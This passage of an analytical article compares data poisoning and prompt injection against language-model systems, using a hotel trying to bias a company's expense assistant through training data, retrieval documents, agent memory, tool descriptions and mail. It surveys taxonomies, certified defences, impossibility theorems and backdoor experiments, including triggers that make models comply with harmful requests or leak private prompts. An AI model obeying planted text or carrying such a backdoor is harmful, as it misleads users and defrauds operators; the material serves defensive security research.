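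Poisoning is harder to trace because the evidence is some examples in a huge dataset and a change in parameters that nobody can read as text. Programs that remove suspicious training data work best when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so an attacker who poisons a smaller share is less likely to be detected but also less likely to succeed. A company that bought its model can't search the pre-training data, and it can't always audit the parameters as it might audit open-source code.

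A direct injection usually harms the operator or someone whose data the system holds, while an indirect injection often harms the user. Poisoning can mislead honest users by putting a false association in the model's parameters, or harm the operator by adding a backdoor that lets dishonest users remove the model's restrictions.

An operator can stop a direct injection by ending the session and blocking the account, while an indirect one requires someone to delete the planted text. Neither step fixes the underlying weakness, so similar text from another source may still work. With data poisoning, deleting the poisoned text does not repair a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to change the model's parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues list three ways to repair a backdoored model: pruning (removing parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning. Retraining from scratch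 on clean data is the most reliable, but it is very expensive for a large model, and a customer can only ask the developer to do it.

### One hotel and four ways in

The expense assistant shows how these differences combine. Suppose a hotel wants the assistant to overstate the hotel's value for money when employees ask where to stay. The hotel is an outsider with a mild goal, which it could pursue through any of four entry points.

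| | Pre-training data | Fine-tuning data | Policy library | Incoming mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the hotel must control | Public pages that a developer collects and keeps | Its own letters in the company's past cases | A document that the company adds | A message |
| What it must know | What developers tend to collect | That the company trains on past cases | What employees are likely to ask | The address, and that an assistant handles the mail |
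| When the bias appears | After a developer trains a new model and the company adopts it | After the next fine-tuning | When a search fetches the document | When the assistant opens the message |
| Who gets biased answers | Possibly users at every company that has the model | Employees of this company | Employees whose questions bring up the document | Usually one employee |
| How long it lasts | Until the company moves to a clean model | Until the company retrains without the letters | Until someone corrects or deletes the document | Until the task ends, unless the assistant saves a note |
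| What trace it leaves | Pages among trillions of tokens, which the company cannot inspect | Letters in the company's own files | The document, and perhaps a record of who supplied it | The message and the sender's address |
| Who is harmed | Many companies, their staff and rival hotels | This company, its staff and rival hotels | This company, its staff and rival hotels | The employee who asked, the company and rival hotels |
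| What removes it | A new or repaired model from the developer | Cleaning the files and fine-tuning again from the bought-in model | Deleting the document | Deleting the message and any notes based on it |

Pre-training data is a poor target for a hotel interested in one company because the attack is slow, the hotel cannot tell which model the company will buy, and most of the people affected would be outside the company. The policy library looks like a much better target, because one document can keep influencing answers for months and the company may have asked the hotel for a price list anyway.

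In the fine-tuning route, the hotel controls its letters but not the labels, which are the decisions finance officers made in the past cases. This restriction, which the table leaves out, makes the attack clean-label poisoning. Experiments would have to determine how many letters the hotel needs.

The library and mail columns are also ambiguous about what the hotel writes. It could plant an instruction or send a price list with false prices. The false price list might bias the assistant just as well, although it contains no instruction.

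### Documents planted in a retrieval library

Vassilev and colleagues classify such documents as indirect prompt injection, under the name "knowledge base poisoning". They cite PoisonedRAG, a study of attacks that make a RAG system give a chosen answer to particular questions, and Phantom, in which a single poisoned document produced several kinds of misbehaviour. NIST's classification follows from the capability involved, resource control, and fits its definition of prompt injection, which does not require the untrusted input to be an instruction. But elsewhere Vassilev and colleagues explain the weakness in terms of malicious instructions in data, and a false price list contains no instructions.

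RAG poisoning could fall under two entries on OWASP's list for language-model applications, one on poisoning and one on vector and embedding weaknesses. In its AI Exchange, OWASP files the attack as "augmentation data manipulation", which it calls very similar to data poisoning. MITRE's ATLAS has a separate entry for RAG poisoning.

Other sources use the terms differently. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) lists prompt injection and data poisoning as separate attacks on RAG. SC Media describes data poisoning as perhaps the most insidious risk to the databases behind RAG, and counts manipulated prompts among its causes. Anyone who reads that "data poisoning" affected a RAG system should therefore check whether the attacker corrupted the model or a document.

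The distinction matters when repairing a system. To counter poisoning, OWASP recommends, among other measures, keeping information from users in a searchable database, so that an operator can correct mistakes without retraining the model. But anyone who can write to the database can then influence answers immediately instead of after the next training run.

### Corrupted agent memory

Agent memory is like a policy library in which the system writes some of the documents. In an example from OWASP, customer-support agents share a store of product knowledge. Someone submits a support request containing a made-up returns policy, and one agent saves a summary of the request. Other agents then give the false policy to other customers until someone finds and deletes the entry.

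The example doesn't quite fit its category. OWASP defines augmentation data manipulation as the result of a conventional attack on stored data, such as a break-in, but the person in the example only sends an ordinary request, and an agent writes the data. The attacker therefore needs only query access. The example also weakens the rule that direct attacks harm mainly the operator, because one user's input misleads other users.

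OWASP distinguishes three problems that need different controls. Harmful text may affect only the current session, which is usually ordinary prompt injection. It may corrupt a long-term store that later sessions search, or it may pass from one session to the next through some other shared state. For stored memory, OWASP recommends recording who wrote each entry, when, and from what source, so that investigators can trace false entries. It acknowledges that telling legitimate updates from malicious ones remains difficult.

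OWASP's separate list of risks for agents includes "Memory & Context Poisoning", numbered ASI06 in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. *OWASP ASI06*, a guide from the software vendor Vectorize, contrasts this category with prompt injection, which the guide describes as resetting when a session ends. That contrast no longer works well, because OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications counts persistent injections as prompt injection. Even a co-lead of the ASI06 entry describes one memory attack as "persistent prompt injection" in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

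MITRE's ATLAS technique *Memory* describes direct or indirect prompt injection as the way an attacker plants a memory, and the altered memory as the way the attack persists into later chats. This seems the clearest of the descriptions because it separates the method from the result. NIST's index has no class for memory attacks. A planted memory fits the general definition of prompt injection if it came from untrusted input, but whether the injection is direct or indirect depends on whether the attacker was the user.

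### Altered tool descriptions

When an outside supplier provides one of an agent's tools, it often also provides the description that the model reads. Suppose the company's expense assistant uses an outside currency converter, and someone changes the converter's description after the company has approved it. The new text enters the model's context whenever the tool is available to the assistant, even if the assistant never uses it.

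Security researchers usually call an attack through a tool's description "tool poisoning", although the text changes the model's context c and not its parameters θ. A tool description differs from an email mainly in getting more trust, since the developer chose the tool and puts its description among the system's own instructions.

NIST has no class for altered tool descriptions. Vassilev and colleagues mention third-party plugins as part of the AI supply chain, but their chapter on the supply chain develops only data poisoning and model poisoning attacks. Altering a tool description requires resource control, which points to indirect prompt injection. On OWASP's list for agents, the closest category is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", but an altered description that redirects an agent could also count as "Agent Goal Hijack", the first category on FINOS's copy of the list. ATLAS has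 a separate entry for tool poisoning. The supply-chain label is useful because it identifies the tool's supplier as the party that has to fix the problem, but it doesn't show what the text did to the model.

### Systems that train on their own logs

Some systems learn from records of their own operation, so text they receive as input may later become training data. The problem is older than language models. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that watch for attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining may train the detector to ignore a real attack. NIST classifies this as data poisoning.

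According to OWASP's chapter on development-time threats, if a model trains continuously on data from the live system, operators have to protect that data there. The ATLAS technique that fits an attack on this data is Poison Training Data.

The expense assistant would have the same problem if the company added its recent decisions to next year's fine-tuning data. If an injected email had led the assistant to approve an improper invoice and nobody noticed, that approval might become an example of how to handle claims, even if the attacker had not planned this. Deleting the email and correcting the record would remove the problem before the next fine-tuning, but afterwards the company would also have to retrain the model.

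### Two tests and where they disagree

One way to sort these cases is to call an attack poisoning if it changed the model's parameters and injection if it did not. Another is to call it injection only if the planted text gives an order, rather than just stating a falsehood.

| Case | NIST | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | Parameters changed? | Order or falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted document in a RAG library | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoning, vector weaknesses or augmentation data manipulation | RAG poisoning | No | Either |
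| Corrupted memory | No separate class | Memory and context poisoning, or prompt injection | Memory | No | Either |
| Altered tool description | No separate class; plugins are part of the supply chain | Closest to agentic supply chain | Tool poisoning | No | Either |
| Training on logs that contain planted text | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Yes, after the next training run | Either |

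The tests give the same result in simple cases. False claims about a hotel in the fine-tuning data are poisoning by both, and an email that orders the assistant to recommend the hotel is injection by both. The results differ for a false price list in the library. It is not poisoning by the first test, because it leaves the parameters unchanged, and not injection by the second, because it gives no order, so strictly speaking it is neither attack. If a company trains on a log that contains an injected order, the attack is poisoning by the first test, because the parameters change, and injection by the second, because the planted text is an instruction.

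The parameter test is better for planning repairs. If the attack left the model's parameters unchanged, the company can remove the attacker's text and keep using the same model. Otherwise, it needs a different model or more training, and it may depend on an outside developer for either.

The second test helps with detection. Software that looks for instructions in documents will not catch a false price list, because the list contains none. Someone would have to compare the prices with a trusted source. But checking facts may not reveal an instruction hidden in an otherwise accurate document.

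But instructions and falsehoods are not always easy to tell apart. The made-up returns policy in OWASP's example is a false statement about the company's rules, and an agent that treats it as true will follow it as it would an instruction. O'Flaherty quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, who describes memory poisoning as planting "a false fact or instruction", without separating them. Language models have no built-in way to separate them either, so the parameter test is more dependable when the two tests conflict.

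## What theory proves about each attack

A formal statement of data poisoning includes a training run because the attack changes the model's parameters, whereas prompt injection changes the model's input and can be stated formally without one. This difference affects both what an attacker must work out and what a defender can prove.

### The two attacks as equations

Researchers usually write poisoning as a two-level problem, as Cinà and colleagues do in their review. The attacker chooses some data, and the learner then fits a model to the mixture:

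maximise G(θ\*) over D′ in P, where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ D′; θ)

D is the clean training data and D′ is what the attacker adds. P is the set of additions the attacker can make, for example additions of at most 100 letters. L is the loss, which is high when a model with parameters θ predicts the training data badly. Training on the combined data D ∪ D′ produces the parameters θ\* with the lowest loss, and G measures how well those parameters serve the attacker.

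The kinds of poisoning differ only in G and P. In availability poisoning, G is the model's error on ordinary inputs. In targeted poisoning, G is the number of chosen inputs that get the answer the attacker wants. For a backdoor, G is the number of successes on inputs that carry the trigger, usually minus a penalty for errors on inputs that don't. Clean-label poisoning is a restriction on P.

An attacker would have to train a model on a candidate D′ to find out exactly how good it is, which helps explain why Cinà and colleagues found that the more sophisticated methods required too much computation for large models. The equation also idealises the learner. Nobody finds the exact minimum for a large language model, and a developer may filter the data before training and train the model further afterwards.

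*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection as an attack on the data given to a model that is already trained. An application joins an instruction s to data x and returns f(s ⊕ x), where f is the model and ⊕ means placing one text after another. The attacker replaces x with compromised data x̃, built from the original data and the attacker's own task. The attack succeeds if f(s ⊕ x̃) accomplishes that task instead of the user's. The attacker cannot change s, and the threat model assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. In the notation of the poisoning equation, the attacker maximises G(f(s ⊕ x̃)) over x̃ while θ stays fixed, so testing each candidate x̃ takes one query rather than a training run.

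Liu and colleagues' definition is narrower than NIST's because it requires the attacker to inject an instruction, with or without accompanying data, so a false price list in the policy library doesn't count. The word "instead" also fits poorly when the expense assistant answers an employee's question and approves a hotel's invoice, because it has done both the user's task and the attacker's. The definition suits applications with a single task, such as spam detection, better than it suits agents.

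### A vote that limits poisoning

Some defences against poisoning come with a proof, called a certificate, that a certain number of poisoned examples cannot change a particular answer. The clearest is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It works for classifiers:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number, assigns every example to one of k partitions. The number depends only on the example itself.
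2. The developer trains k separate classifiers, one on each partition.
3. All k classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

If an attacker inserts one example, the hash function sends it to one partition and leaves the other k − 1 unchanged. Levine and Feizi make training deterministic by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds, so the classifiers trained on the unchanged partitions cast the same votes as before. One inserted example can therefore change at most one vote, whatever it contains. The same holds for one deleted example.

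One changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two, because the winner may lose a vote that the runner-up gains. The result therefore stays the same as long as the number of changed votes is below about half the lead.

Suppose the company trains 250 such classifiers on its past expense cases, and each can refuse a claim, approve it or refer it to a person. On one hotel's invoice, 140 vote to refuse, 80 to approve and 30 to refer. With 29 poisoned examples, the closest possible result is 111 to 109, and refusal still wins. With 30, the vote could be tied at 110. Ties go to whichever class comes earlier in a fixed list, so the vote tolerates 30 poisoned examples if refusal is listed before approval, and 29 otherwise.

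Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may fall into different partitions. Rewriting old letters would be only half as effective for the hotel as adding new ones.

The company can calculate all this without knowing whether its data are clean, because the theorem covers any two training sets that differ by no more than the certified number of changes. If the company's files contain 20 poisoned letters, the clean files are within that number of changes and would have produced the same refusal. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

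A certificate promises only that the answer will not change. If clean data would have led to a wrong answer, the certificate protects the wrong answer. For this reason Levine and Feizi count a test image only if the vote classifies it correctly and its certificate is large enough. They report results for handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images) and small photographs (CIFAR-10, 50,000):

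| Dataset | Partitions | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, because the vote gets fewer than half right |

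More partitions allow a larger lead in the vote, but each classifier then learns from fewer examples. Digits are easy enough to classify that 20 images per classifier still produce a useful vote. That is too few for photographs, and the best result for them in the table protects half the test images against nine changes in a training set of 50,000.

Later work improved the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to make accurate predictions, then a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation with the most data-efficient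 learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

The method looks impractical for a large language model. A developer would have to train hundreds of models, each on a small part of the data, run them all, and find a way to take a vote among free-text outputs. The method is more realistic for a company with a narrow classification task and plenty of past cases.

### The same idea for retrieved documents

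Voting can also protect retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because an outsider often controls only some of the documents that a search returns. An ordinary RAG system puts all of them into one context, where a single hostile passage can affect how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG, which splits the passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so that a hostile passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The system then combines the answers.

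For multiple-choice questions, the system can combine the model's answers by a simple vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, one of them hostile, and puts each in its own group. The answers from the nine honest passages split six to three. The hostile passage can add one vote to the three, so the six still win. Here each hostile passage narrows the lead by one vote, not two, because it adds a vote without reversing an honest one.

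Free-text answers are harder to compare, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords whose counts pass a threshold, without seeing any passages. To compute a certificate, a program works out which keywords an attacker could push above or keep below the threshold, generates every final answer that could result, and takes the worst one.

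Xiang and colleagues mostly tested the case of one hostile passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG got 71% right without an attack, and for 38% of questions they could prove that the answer would remain correct whatever the hostile passage contained. Ordinary RAG got 69% right but had no such guarantee. The proof covers both false information, such as the false price list, and orders, such as the hidden instruction, and it holds against adaptive attacks.

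All of this depends on having several sources for the same fact. Xiang and colleagues note that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person could not tell which answer was right. If there is only one group of passages, a single malicious passage can control the output.

An agent that opens an invoice is in that position because the invoice is the only document that contains its amount and bank details, so no honest passages exist to outvote it. Running 250 copies of the model wouldn't help, because all 250 would read the same hostile text. The vote in Deep Partition Aggregation works only because most classifiers never see the poisoned example. The policy library falls in between. Several travel guides might independently give a city's typical room rate, but usually only the hotel supplies its price list.

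### Limits on defences against poisoning

Three negative results show what defenders cannot expect in general, and each depends on an assumption that may or may not hold in practice.

Matthew Jagielski and colleagues proved in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) that no defence can stop certain attacks on a subpopulation, such as all claims from one small town. They assume that the learner's decisions about a subpopulation depend only on training examples from it, so the theorem doesn't cover a learner that also uses evidence from similar towns. Under this assumption, an attacker can outweigh the honest examples in a subpopulation by adding about as many poisoned ones. If n examples fall into k subpopulations, the smallest has at most n/k of them, so the attacker may need very few poisoned examples compared with the size of the dataset. The result fits with partition voting, where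 a rare kind of claim would probably produce a narrow lead and a small certificate.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), by Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues, shows that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. If finance officers nearly always approve invoices with a certain hotel chain's letterhead, the chain may be reliable, or someone may have planted the pattern. The training data could look the same either way. Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and derive a detection method with a guarantee. Detection therefore isn't ruled out, but every detector relies on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Partition voting avoids this problem because it doesn't try to identify the poisoned examples.

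Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues consider an attacker who carries out the training, which is model control rather than data poisoning. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, such an attacker can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find by sending queries. For some simple kinds of network, and under a further cryptographic assumption, even someone who inspects the parameters and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. The paper does not prove this stronger result for large language models. Still, good test results don't prove that a model a company buys has no backdoor, and partition voting can't help because the company didn't do the training.

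### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

For prompt injection, the property that researchers would most like to prove is that a model never treats data as instructions. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave this idea a formal measure. They describe a model as a function g(s, d) of an instruction s and data d, and add a short extra request x, called a probe, to one or the other:

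separation = the average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much two output distributions differ, and the average covers many combinations of instruction, data and probe. If a model simply joins its two inputs, it makes no difference which one contains the probe, so the score is zero. A high score means that the model behaves differently when the probe is in the data than when it is in the instruction.

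Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has far too many possible outputs. So Zverev and colleagues use probes with a one-word answer that would be very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the model judges the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the probe. The score is the share of probes answered as instructions that the model does not also answer as data. If a model answers 80 out of 100 probes as instructions, and 60 of those 80 as data too, it scores 20/80, or 25%.

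Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13% and 73%. A better prompt raised GPT-4 from 21% to 95%, though GPT-4 had helped generate the test data. Fine-tuning brought the seven smaller models to an average of about 95%, but they then answered only 50% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 68%. *ASIDE* (2025), a follow-up, gives instruction tokens and data tokens different internal representations, which raises the score, again in single-turn exchanges.

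The probes are harmless questions, not designed to get past a defence, so a high score doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that developers typically cannot provably enforce definitions of separation, and that hostile data can do harm through a tool's arguments even if the agent follows no outside instructions. Even with perfect separation, an assistant could pay an invoice into an account number supplied by a fraudster while treating the number purely as data.

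### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Database programmers have a proven way to separate commands from data, which makes the comparison with SQL injection attractive. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places prompt injection and SQL injection in a family of attacks that exploit the mixing of the two. The family also includes buffer overflows, in which oversized input spills into memory that controls a program. Programmers solved SQL injection by using parameterised queries rather than by getting better at recognising malicious ones.

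David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection. But in December 2025 he objected that the comparison may lead security professionals to expect an equivalent fix, and so to build systems that are safe only if that fix works. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

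The comparison seems right about the cause but misleading about the remedy. A parameterised query works because the programmer knows beforehand which part is a value, and because a value never needs to change the command. Neither is true of an assistant that handles letters. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If that is true, it should affect what the assistant does. A defence that stopped the email from having any influence would block honest refunds as well as fraudulent ones.

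### Impossibility results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers contain attempted proofs that no complete defence exists. Their assumptions differ considerably, and their theorems tend to prove less than their titles suggest.

Many companies put a filter in front of a model to reject dangerous prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient filter can do this reliably. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect its parameters. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers work on them. The first assumption is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would need as much computation and raise the same questions of trust. But the theorem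 concerns specially constructed models, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. It also covers harmful prompts in general, so it bears more directly on jailbreaks than on instructions hidden in a document such as an invoice. It rules out a filter that works for every model, but leaves open how well a filter might work for a particular one.

Defences inside the model are the subject of Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory, however the texts are worded or encoded. Their argument has three parts:

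- Trusted and untrusted tokens share one internal representation, so the model can't always infer where a token came from. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is a distance that equals 1 only if the two sources never produce overlapping representations. At a TV of 0.9, the error is 5%.
- Untrusted text enters the calculations that lead to the model's decisions.
- Anyone can rewrite a text in endless ways, while training covers only a finite number of them.

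Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such models, but their proof shows only that training on finitely many examples cannot guarantee the property. A model could still have the property. For example, a model that refused every tool request would have it because its decisions would never vary, though the model would be useless. Having the property also does not ensure resistance to injection. A model that followed every injected instruction, however it was worded, would be perfectly consistent but completely insecure. The theorem does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or in which software outside the model decides which tool requests to allow.

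The theorem in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is simpler and harder to get around. Suppose the assistant receives the same refund email, with the same evidence, in two situations. In one the head of department approved the refund, and in the other a fraudster invented the approval. Because the assistant cannot distinguish the two, it must pay with the same probability p in both. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability p and refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

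This proof would apply equally to a human clerk with the same email and no telephone, because it uses nothing specific to language models. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state, the result applies only where a true and a false situation look identical, and they do not prove that every deployment contains such a pair. Checking the claim with the head of department would remove the ambiguity. But each method of verification covers only some claims, and an assistant that has to ask a person about every claim saves little work.

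### A guarantee that limits actions

A defender can also accept that the model may be fooled and restrict what it can do afterwards. One rule, which David C relays from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's letter should not be able to send mail from the company's account, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

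*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a rule under which the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The timing matters because the model may act on an injection at any point after reading it, so a block placed just before the agent's own sensitive steps could come too late. The paper proves that, under this rule, an agent with a fixed plan is secure against leaks relative to a reference agent. The proof does not require the model to recognise an attack, but it assumes that each injection asks for a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

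The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't guarantee that a summary of the letter will be accurate. It also excludes agents in which the model chooses every tool call, because they don't fix a plan before reading untrusted text. For the theorem to cover the expense assistant, which is one of these agents, the company would have to fix the steps for each batch of claims before the assistant opened any mail, and the assistant could no longer reply to a hotel after reading its letter.

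## Training experiments on data poisoning

Partition voting guarantees that a classifier's answer will withstand a certain number of poisoned examples. An ordinary language model has no such guarantee. Nobody can calculate from its design how many poisoned documents would corrupt it, so researchers train models on poisoned data and test them.

### The design these studies share

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers train one model on clean data and another, with the same architecture and settings, on data that contains some poison. They then compare the models on two kinds of test. The first measures how well the attack achieved its goal. For a backdoor, the usual metric is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. The second measures ordinary performance on inputs without the trigger.

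*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a small study of image classifiers, compared a clean baseline for each classifier with separate retraining runs in which 5%, 10% and 20% of the examples were poisoned. The test images came in two versions, with and without the trigger.

Researchers need to test a poisoned model on ordinary inputs as well as on inputs containing the trigger, because a developer would notice a backdoor that ruined the model's ordinary performance. They should also test the trigger on a model trained on clean data, because a strange enough input can make any model misbehave. Since training depends partly on chance (the starting parameters, the order of the data), careful researchers repeat each run several times. Repetition is expensive when every run means pre-training a language model, so some of the results below come from a single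 run and are less reliable.

To test the hotel's letters this way, the company would fine-tune its expense assistant twice, once with the letters and once without, and compare how the two versions handled the hotel's invoices and everyone else's.

### Worms, spam and street signs

In 2006, Roberto Perdisci and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a program that generated worm signatures from suspicious network traffic. The attacker controlled part of that traffic, because a worm can send dummy messages along with the infectious ones. They found that with enough dummy traffic in the collection, the resulting signatures no longer recognised the worm.

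In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues tested an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker could write some of the training emails but not choose their labels. They measured how much legitimate mail the retrained filter stopped delivering, and found that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

*BadNets*, a 2017 study by Gu and colleagues, assumed a far stronger attacker. The attacker was a company that trains a model for a customer, so it controlled the whole training process and not only some of the data. The backdoored street-sign detector did about as well as a clean one on ordinary signs but misread signs that carried a small sticker. The study also gave early evidence that further training may not remove a backdoor. After the model was retrained for a different task, the sticker still cut accuracy by about 25% on average.

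### The first experiments on language models

Pre-training a language model is expensive, so researchers began with the later stages of training. Alexander Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning of a model called T5. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 100 poisoned examples made T5 treat an arbitrary word or phrase as negative. In principle, an attacker could make a model classify every review that mentions a particular hotel chain as negative.

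Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who is one of the annotators comparing answers for human feedback. The attacker tries to plant a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request. Poisoning about 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the backdoor reached the final language model reliably only when the attacker controlled around 5%. The difference is probably because the annotator can influence the language model's answers only through the reward model.

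The first team to poison pre-training itself and follow the effect through to a finished chatbot was Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. The attacker supplied 0.1% of those tokens, knew nothing about the model's design, and had no influence over post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on clean data. Zhang and colleagues tried four goals in separate models:

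| Attacker's goal | Needs a trigger? | What they measured | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce gibberish | Yes | Share of answers that a second model found extremely improbable | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Make the model repeat its private prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that appeared in the answer | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
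| Make the model comply with harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe answers | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Make the model favour a product or a false fact | No | Whether the favoured answer was more probable than its rival | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The fourth goal is closest to what the hotel wants. It needs no trigger, so it affects anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the amount of poisoned data for the gibberish attack, the easiest of the four, and found that poisoning 0.001% of the tokens was still enough.

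Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) tested a more worrying kind of content at the same percentage. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers normally use to evaluate medical models, so those benchmarks did not help detect the problem.

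### Why 250 documents upset the percentages

By early 2025, researchers usually described an attacker's strength as a share of the training data. If poisoning requires a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter. An attacker would therefore have to write more text as models grow, until the amount became impractical.

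Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in October 2025. Their training sets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The arithmetic looks like this:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 0.1% of the tokens | Poisoned documents needed for 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
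|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million (half the usual data) | 6 billion | 6 million | About 3,600 | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 12 million | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | About 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | About 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The 250 documents worked at every size. If their effect depended on their share of the training data, they should have been about 43 times weaker in the last row than in the first.

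Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues on models of four sizes, trained with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, training 72 models in total.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger means visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase ended above 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

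"Near-constant" is a fair but loose description, because the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, 250 poisoned documents increased perplexity by roughly 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the others. The gibberish started after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models, somewhat sooner than in the smallest.

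Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may keep the additional clean data from diluting the poison's effect. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. A rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so billions of extra tokens contain nothing that contradicts the association the model has learned.

Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In the first, the team resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in its training data. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the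 attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service showed the same pattern.

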